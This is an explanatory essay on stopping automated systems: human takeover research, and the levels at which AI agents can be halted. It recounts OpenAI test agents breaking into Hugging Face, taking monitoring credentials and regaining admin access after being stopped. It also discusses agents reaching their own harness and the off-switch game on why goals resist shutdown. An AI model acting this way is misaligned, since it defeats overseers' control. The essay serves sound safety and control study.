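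The formula also shows that a company can shorten the wait by adding staff, withdrawing cars or making requests rarer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. On that view, Waymo should have had more staff ready or withdrawn cars sooner. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It also now marks blackout areas for its cars so that they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks and leaves more of the decisions at dark junctions to the software.

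More staff would not help if the cars couldn't reach them, and the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, whereas Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issue that needed new rules. The city has the better case, because hundreds of cars stopping together can obstruct a whole district even when one car stopping would be harmless.

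### Graded stops

Designers can reduce these dangers by providing several degrees of stop between normal running and a full halt. The table gives examples.

| Degree | Chemical plant | Railway | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reduce the feed | Run trains at caution | Lower the cars' speed |
| Restrict | Keep people away from the unit | Run through a station without stopping | Accept no new rides |
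| Isolate | Close off the leaking section | Close one stretch of line | Keep cars out of the affected area |
| Halt | Shut down and depressurise | Stop the train and protect it from behind | Park, or stop in the lane if moving is worse |

California's refinery rule includes a version of this for leaks like the one at Richmond. Before employees may go near a leak, the employer must isolate the leaking equipment, shut down and depressurise the process, or set conditions for the work that are at least as safe as a shutdown.

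Having more options means someone has to choose between them, which lengthens the deciding term in the time condition. At Holland Park, the driver had to diagnose the problem before he could pick a door procedure, and passengers were climbing out before he had finished. Giving the choice to software saves time, but software can still make mistakes. Cruise's software could either stay put or pull over, and it chose wrongly within seconds. Uber's engineers had even programmed the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 to wait one second before braking hard, so that the software could rule out false alarms.

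Much of the choice can be made in advance, while there is time to think. California requires refineries to write down the conditions under which an emergency shutdown is mandatory, so that operators don't have to weigh the alternatives when one occurs. Waymo could likewise start withdrawing cars whenever the number of waiting requests reaches a preset limit. It would sometimes withdraw cars needlessly, but on December 20 it might have started doing so before the ambulance set out.

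## What taking over asks of a person

Rules written in advance cover only the emergencies somebody foresaw. For the rest, most automated systems depend on a person who notices that something is wrong, works out what it is and takes control. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself weakens a person's ability to do this. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

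### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers can't automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But people learn to control a process by controlling it, and operators no longer get that practice once the process is automated.

Manual skill fades without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make a few well-timed adjustments and it settles. Beginners overshoot, and the process swings around the target. After years of only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to happen when the process is already going wrong and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

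Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills operators had gained by running them by hand, which the next generation would not have.

A person controlling a process keeps a mental picture of what it is doing and is about to do. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

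Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a controller keeps a tank's level steady by adjusting an inlet that can supply up to 50 litres a second, while production draws 20. A leak starts and grows by one litre a second every minute. The controller opens the inlet further to compensate, so the level stays steady for half an hour. Then the inlet is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator must take over with a leak of 30 litres a second and no spare supply. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual movements in the controls they adjust.

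Watching for such signs is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can write numbers down without taking them in.

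The supervisor also has to judge a machine that the owners installed because it decides better than people do. If the computer weighs more information, faster, than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge asks on what basis, if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions. Large teams of AI agents raise the same difficulty. During an internal test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, according to Perez. A supervisor reading one message every ten seconds would have needed more than 194 hours to read them all.

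Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper has little data on how large these effects are, but later experiments provide some.

### Complacency

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults a simulated flight with three jobs to do at once. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervise an automatic system that monitored four gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected most of them. The participants knew it would miss some, and they had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

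For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, the people with the alternating system caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant system did much worse and stayed that way. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

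Surprisingly, people whose automation missed seven faults in every block were no more alert than those whose automation missed two. Their checking seems to have dulled because the system behaved the same way throughout.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants. A gap in fault detection between automation of constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected faults very efficiently and the gap disappeared.

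The second result makes the word "complacency" seem unfair. The participants had two other tasks that constantly needed their hands and eyes, so they shifted attention away from the one that seemed to be running fine without them. Real operators have other work too. The single-task result is also less reassuring than it seems, because the display had 16 faults every ten minutes, far more than a control room where one occurs every few months.

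A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice did not remove it. The review also describes *automation bias*, in which people rely on an imperfect decision aid instead of their own checks. They miss problems the aid doesn't flag, or follow its advice when that advice is wrong. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

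### Why people miss rare faults

Even someone who is looking carefully tends to miss things that seldom appear. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many such tasks, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets became rarer.

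Most of this comes from a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target, and little from any loss of ability to see it. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $d'$ measure how far apart targets and harmless items look, and let $c$ measure how far the observer's threshold lies above the neutral point halfway between them. If the evidence varies according to a normal distribution, then

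$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi(c - d'/2), \quad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi(-c - d'/2)$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an observer with a $d'$ of 2.5. With a neutral threshold, this person misses about 11% of targets and raises a false alarm on 11% of harmless items. If the threshold rises to 0.8, misses climb to 33% and false alarms fall to 2%, though the observer sees exactly as well as before.

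The shift makes sense to the observer. If 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon, a screener using the neutral threshold finds 89 of the weapons and raises about 1,045 false alarms. Using the higher threshold reduces the false alarms to 200, but the screener then finds only 67 weapons. A screener who has opened hundreds of harmless suitcases will naturally drift towards the higher threshold. Whether this is a mistake depends on how bad it is to miss a weapon.

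Professionals also miss rare targets. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

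Driving is closer than image search to supervising a machine, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when these were rare. Caruso and colleagues add that in one of these studies the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether it was right. Their explanation is that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers makes observers more reluctant to report a target. If so, staying alert in a control room is harder because operators learn after every uneventful shift that there was nothing to find.

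Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing missed targets, including slower answers and a second searcher, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised the number of false alarms.

### Getting back into the loop

After noticing a fault, a person still has to decide what to do about it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those with low *situation awareness*, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide what to do. Awareness fell less when people had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving it.

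A car travels a long way during this delay. Suppose a driver needs two seconds to look up and take the wheel, and another five to understand the traffic. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 60 metres before the driver can steer and more than 200 before the driver can steer sensibly. Measuring only how quickly hands reach the wheel would therefore underestimate the delay. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Of the studies it cites on mental workload, some found a level unsuited to the task, while others found much the same level as in manual driving.

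If Bainbridge was right, more automation should make normal operation better and failures worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The loss was greatest when the automation went beyond helping people understand a situation and chose the action for them. These averages are rough, because the analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and ignored how large the differences were.

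The sharpest dispute is about who took part in the studies. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. Among air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no measurable effect, and in a study of drone routing by military personnel, more automation made normal performance worse. Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The operators followed procedures with four degrees of computer assistance, and more automation did not make them worse at handling a fault.

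Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect, because a valve in the plant stuck while the computerised procedures kept working. It is not surprising that working procedures didn't hinder the operators. A proper test would need the procedures themselves to stop or give bad advice. Wickens and colleagues add that the experiment used few crews and had no measure of normal performance, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

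That objection is a good one, and it leaves very little evidence either way about professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. It would still be unwise to assume that expertise protects people, because experts show both complacency and the rare-target effect.

### The go-around that pilots don't make

People sometimes fail to take over even when they have the skill and awareness to do so. Pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an international aviation safety body. They usually know the approach is unstable and have the skill to abandon it.

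Experience probably teaches pilots to continue unstable approaches. Suppose one in 1,000 ends in an accident if the pilot continues. A pilot who flies three a year for 30 years, and continues every time, has a 91% chance of never having an accident from one. Each safe landing looks like evidence that the limit is too strict. Going around always takes extra fuel and time, and the pilot has to explain the delay to the passengers.

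Some of those pilots may be right to continue. An approach that is slightly too fast counts as unstable, and continuing it may be no more dangerous than climbing away and trying again. But the airlines wrote the rule so that pilots would not have to make this judgement close to the ground, and nearly all of them make it anyway. A person who has to carry out a mandatory stop therefore still decides whether it happens.

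### When pilot and computer disagree

An emergency stop button always overrides the machine. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its designers have to decide whether the computer can override the pilot when the pilot commands something dangerous.

Airbus and Boeing differ in how far they let a pilot override the flight computers. On an Airbus A320, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and in normal operation they limit the bank angle to 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the stick. This limit follows from the load on the wings in a level turn, which is $1/\cos\phi$ times the aircraft's weight at a bank angle $\phi$. At 67 degrees the load is about 2.5 times the weight, roughly what an airliner's structure must be able to bear in service. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn beyond 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot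 who keeps turning it can bank more steeply.

A limit that pilots can't exceed lets them maneuver hard, for instance to avoid a mountain, without worrying about stalling or overloading the aircraft. The case for letting pilots exceed the limit is that no designer foresees every emergency, and bending the airframe may be better than hitting the ground. With both kinds of limit, the pilot chooses how to fly and the computer responds only to the result. This fits Bainbridge's suggestion that automatic checks on human error should usually apply to the effects of an action rather than the steps a person takes.

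A hard limit can be harmful when its sensors are wrong. On the 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading, and a computer enforcing a hard limit could likewise override a pilot who is right. Airbus designed its computers to compare several sensors and drop some of the limits when the readings can't be trusted. This safeguard brings back Bainbridge's problem, because it gives the pilot more authority in the middle of a malfunction, when he or she is used to flying with the limits in place.

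Hard limits are better where the danger is well understood and the measurement is reliable, as with an airliner's bank angle. Where either is doubtful, it seems wiser to let a person exceed the limit through deliberate effort.

### When the override is the mistake

People also overrule machines that are working properly. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators' standing and confidence depended partly on their skill, so automation gave them a reason to take over even when nothing was wrong. Bainbridge also quotes a study in which people let the computer do most of the assigning when there was little work, but overrode it much more often when there was a lot and they had the least time to think. In another study, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the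 operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

Whether an override does more good than harm depends on how often the machine is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which it is wrong, $d$ the chance that the person then overrules it correctly, and $f$ the chance that the person overrules it when it was right. If a correct override averts harm $H$ and a mistaken one causes harm $C$, overrides help on balance when

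$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{f}{d} \cdot \frac{C}{H}$

As a machine improves, human override can start to do more harm than good, even if the supervisor is as competent as before. For example, a supervisor might catch 70% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrule 1% of its correct decisions, with both kinds of mistake equally harmful. If the machine errs once in 20 decisions, then in 1,000 decisions the supervisor fixes 35 errors and introduces about 10. If a better machine errs only once in 1,000, the same supervisor fixes an average of 0.7 errors and still introduces about 10.

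This is a serious argument for removing some overrides, and it will get stronger as automated systems improve. It fails where the machine's rare errors are catastrophic. If $H$ is 100 times $C$, the same supervisor is worth having as long as the machine errs more than about once in 7,000 decisions. The rare-target effect raises that threshold, however. A supervisor who catches only 27% of such errors, as players did with the scarcest items in the screening game, is worth having only if the machine errs more than about once in 2,700 decisions.

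Designers can also change how much harm a mistaken override does. A remote supervisor who can stop a delivery robot but not steer it can do little damage on an empty pavement, so even a poor judge of the robot's errors is useful there. Letting the same person steer raises $C$, so the job requires better judgement.

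## Where an AI system can be switched off

People can halt an AI agent at any link in the chain of software, accounts and computers it acts through, rather than with a single stop button like a delivery robot's. Parts of this chain may belong to different companies, and the choice of link determines who has to act, how long the stop takes and who else loses service. In the recorded incidents where someone could have stopped a harmful AI agent but nobody did, Perez found that people mostly lacked the technical means, not the legal authority.

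### One action, from the model to the chip

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent's model runs on a provider's servers and produces a text request to copy the next batch of records. The request has no effect until the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, recognises it as a request to use a tool and calls that tool. The tool logs in to the database with a credential (a password or digital token). The command travels over a network, the database carries it out, and the harness adds the result to the text the model reads next.

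*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the places where someone can step in *intervention levels*. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have technical control there and may have no connection with the AI's developer. The table applies this scheme to the shop's agent. The speeds are rough and assume the owner has already decided to act.

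| Level | What a stop does | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Asks the model to stop | The user | When the model next reads its input | Nothing |
| Harness | Ends the loop, so no new requests reach the tools | The shop, or a company that runs the agent for it | Within seconds, though a command already sent may finish | Sub-agents in the same program |
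| Credentials | Makes the database refuse the agent's login | The shop's administrators | Seconds to hours | Everything that shares the login |
| Tool or database | Closes the connection or refuses all changes | The database's operator | Seconds | Possibly the shop's website |
| Network | Blocks traffic to and from the agent's address | The shop, its cloud company or its internet provider | Seconds | Other programs at that address |
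| Serving computers | Rejects the shop's requests, or withdraws the model | The model provider or its cloud company | Seconds for one customer, longer for everyone | Every agent on the account, or every user of the model |
| Chips and power | Disconnects one chip or a whole data centre | The data centre's operator | Immediately, unless backup power takes over | Every job on the hardware |

Most levels have both narrow and broad stops. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. If a known customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking that customer's address or account may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader stops and more coordination.

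An owner can shut off an AI system for one group of users only if it can identify them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations that rely on a model to plan for such a shutdown.

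Cutting the power is easy for someone who knows which servers to disconnect. "You literally unplug a cable," says Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Cutting the power is harder for a government acting from outside. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Officials may not be able to find the machines an AI agent is running on, and in two recent events data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

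### Why the stop belongs outside the model

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. But the message reaches the model as more text, alongside its original task, the files it has read and perhaps a hostile instruction hidden in one of them. If the model has misunderstood its task, it may misunderstand the message too. It may also read the message late, because it doesn't read anything while it waits for a long command to finish. These problems are separate from whether the model would obey a message it understood.

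Like a machine's emergency stop, an agent's stop should not depend on the controller, so it has to work whatever the model outputs. A harness can check a stop signal before every tool call and make no call while the signal is on. Because this check is a fixed rule in conventional software, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test how a model responds to a request to stop.

An agent can sometimes reach its own harness, however. A coding agent may have permission to edit files and end programs on the same computer that runs its harness. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) compares such an agent to an insider threat, since the broad access that makes it useful also lets it reach the software meant to restrain it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's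 own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Singapore's technology regulator recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with.

Asking the model to stop is still a useful first step, because it may be able to identify which work is half finished. The shop could ask the agent to close its files and report what remains, and have the harness cut it off after a minute. This resembles a category 1 stop and has the same weakness, since the agent could keep working until the cutoff if nothing checks that it is closing down. A safer harness would allow only a short list of closing actions during that minute and cut the agent off as soon as it attempted any other action.

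### Revoking credentials in the middle of a migration

The shop has 2 million customer records. Every 30 seconds, the agent copies a batch of 10,000 to the new database and then deletes them from the old one. After an hour it has moved 1.2 million. An employee then notices that the agent has been leaving flat numbers out of the addresses, and an administrator revokes its credentials.

Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it at once. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so the administrator also has to close the agent's open connection. Other services accept a token until it expires, even if someone has revoked it. If tokens last an hour and the agent makes a call every three seconds, it can make 600 more calls on average, and 1,200 at worst. Tokens that last five minutes would cut the average to 50.

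Suppose the revocation does take effect immediately, after the agent has copied a batch but before it has deleted the originals. Those 10,000 records are now in both databases. This is a nuisance, but if the agent had deleted each batch before writing the new copy, the records might be gone.

During the move, a small program the agent set up has been directing each of the website's customer lookups to the right database, using the agent's login. When that login stops working, the website can find only the 800,000 customers still in the old database, and the other 1.2 million can't get into their accounts.

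The agent expected to finish within two hours, so it had scheduled a job to erase the old database at two in the morning. The job runs under the database's own account, so revoking the agent's login doesn't stop it. If nobody finds the job in time, it will destroy 790,000 records that the agent never copied.

The administrator would have done better to halt the harness between batches, cancel the scheduled job and give the lookup program another login before revoking the agent's login. Letting the current batch finish would have damaged at most 10,000 more addresses, less than 1% of the number the agent had already damaged. If the agent had been sending customer data to a stranger, though, the administrator should have cut it off at once and repaired the website afterwards.

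### What else a halt leaves behind

An agent may have started *sub-agents*, further agents that work on parts of its task. Sub-agents that run in the same harness stop with it, but any that run elsewhere with their own credentials must each be stopped separately, so someone must have kept a list of them. People outside the company may also keep acting on messages the agent has already sent. For example, a supplier who received a mistaken order will ship the goods unless somebody cancels the order.

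Halting a model leaves its weights intact. These are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can start it again. To withdraw a model, a company therefore has to stop the running programs, find the copies of the weights and restrict access to them.

Engineers can prepare for this by making more of an agent's work reversible. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit. The shop could have made its whole migration reversible by keeping the old records until someone had checked the new ones, though this would have taken some extra storage.

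A halt also needs a condition for restarting. If a finance agent misroutes payments, TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* suggests disabling it and blocking its access until staff have restored the last known working configuration and investigated further.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security staff did not know who or what was behind the intrusion, but they could end it because they controlled the systems under attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they closed the hole, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. This took two days from detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The intrusion had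 spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, a week after the activity at Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already "detected and stopped the activity" by then.

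OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after another alert, the company took a compromised internal server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It added restrictions that day and the next, then resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began on July 8. The stop on July 5 had worked, but OpenAI restarted the tests before the people in charge of incident response understood what the agents had been doing.

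Hugging Face's stop protected Hugging Face but did not halt OpenAI's tests. On July 19, agents under test were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off the alert that finally led to a full response. The same day, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access.

OpenAI then had to shut things down in many separate steps. It ended the active tests, and within the first hours of July 20 it had shut down six software environments that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. OpenAI ended training and use of the main model on July 25. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found one more version from the same family still running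 and shut it down.

Feldgoise and colleagues' first question for anyone ordering a shutdown is where the incident originates. Hugging Face couldn't answer it, so it could act only on its own systems. OpenAI could have acted at the source, but for a week it didn't know it needed to. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had left such safeguards off during the test to measure what the models could do. That is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it made it more important to have an independent monitor with the power to halt the run.

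### Off-switches in chips

Some researchers want to build the off-switch into the chips. Such a chip has to stop by default and run only while it keeps receiving permission, like a machine with a dead-man's control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that if the chip instead shut down on receiving an "off" signal, its owner could block the signal, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip.

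*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an off-switch built into AI chips. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. The block stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever has authority over the chips. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, raises the allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

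The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Tampering is laborious because there are many blocks, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The design can't stop a chip quickly, because withholding a licence has the same effect on the chip as a broken network connection. A chip that can survive a two-day outage will also run for at least two days after the authority decides to stop it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a lost connection. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a signal that must arrive every minute. That would stop a chip quickly, but any network fault longer than a minute would also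 halt the data centre. Petrie's version is therefore better suited to making stolen or smuggled chips useless than to interrupting an agent mid-action.

The secret keys are another weak point. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop for good. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign together, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

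Cloud companies can already cut off customers, but off-switches embedded in chips are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and lists embedded off-switches as "require R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that related on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started in December 2026, these controls would be widespread by the middle of 2032 at the earliest. A political objection may be harder to overcome, because few governments would want to depend on chips that another country could switch off. Sharing authority over the switch among several countries might help, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

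Slowing a chip is an alternative to stopping it. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted the fast memory that feeds its processors. The strongest restrictions cut performance on typical AI calculations by 80%, and speed settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a tenth of a millisecond. At a fifth of the speed, work that took an agent one minute takes five, which gives a supervisor more time to step in. This only helps when the model's computing limits the agent's speed, since a command to erase a database runs just as fast once the model has written it.

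### Models that anyone can download

A provider can withdraw a model only while it controls the copies. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody has a list of all the computers that run these models. Stopping such a model everywhere would mean finding every copy, and Vermeer calls a global stop "an almost impossible thing to do". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how far AI would have to spread before an off-switch became infeasible, and suggests a possible danger line: a model whose public release would make an off-switch infeasible.

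Downloaded models rule out relying on a central switch, but the other levels in the table still apply. A downloaded model runs on somebody's computer, and an agent built on it still needs a harness, credentials and a network connection. A shop that runs such an agent can stop it as easily as any other, perhaps more easily, since the shop also controls the computer serving the model. Chip licences would in principle cover downloaded models too, but not on chips that people already own.

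An agent is hard to stop when its operator wants it to keep running. The victim can then protect its own systems but can't reach the source, which was Hugging Face's position in July. Hugging Face didn't know at the time whether the intruder was using a hosted model or a downloaded one. OpenAI turned out to be running the agents and could shut them down. If a hostile operator had been using a downloaded model, no provider could have shut it down, and Hugging Face would have had to keep blocking new attempts until someone located the computers running it.

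Downloadable models also helped to end the incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready. Providers can cut off defenders as well as attackers, so a model that nobody else can withdraw is useful to both.

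## Whether an AI system will accept being stopped

A stop mechanism outside the model works only while the model can't reach it. The OpenAI incident suggests this is hard to guarantee, so it matters whether an AI system's goal gives it a reason to interfere with its off-switch. Researchers have studied this question since at least 2010, mostly with small mathematical models.

### Why a goal can conflict with a stop

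Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch coffee, and its program picks whichever action has the highest expected score. If a person switches the robot off on the way, no coffee arrives and the score is zero. Actions that keep the robot running therefore score higher, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell on this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same holds for most other goals, because a system can rarely achieve them while it is off.

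Here, words such as "prefer" describe only how a program ranks outcomes. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that people can shut down easily because it has no information about its off-switch and no means of reaching it. The concern is about systems that have both that information and a means of reaching the switch.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, so we can't tell what the system will do without knowing how it weighs them. Most proposed solutions try to arrange a system's goals so that accepting a stop scores at least as well as avoiding it.

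### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution is to leave the robot uncertain about what people want. In their game, the robot considers an action without knowing its value to a person, $U$. It can act at once, which bypasses the person and yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer, by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off-switch. The person knows $U$, and the robot's only goal is to maximise the value to that person.

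Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a person who never errs, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off-switch alone.

In general, the robot's gain from deferring to a perfect judge is

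$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, which is 6 in the example. The second is the harm it would risk by acting at once, which is 4. The gain from deferring is the smaller of the two, because the robot compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

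This works only because the person's decision depends on the action's value. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, regardless of the robot's plan, waiting would be worth half of 2, so the robot should act at once.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$

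This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when $e$ reaches 0.4. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting at once.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers only if the person's chance of being wrong is lower than its own. A human override does more good than harm under the same condition, but now the robot applies it. A robot that is 99% sure of its action would defer only to someone who errs less than once in 100 decisions. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 10, the same robot would defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

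Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have the switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off-switch. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| P(C)$

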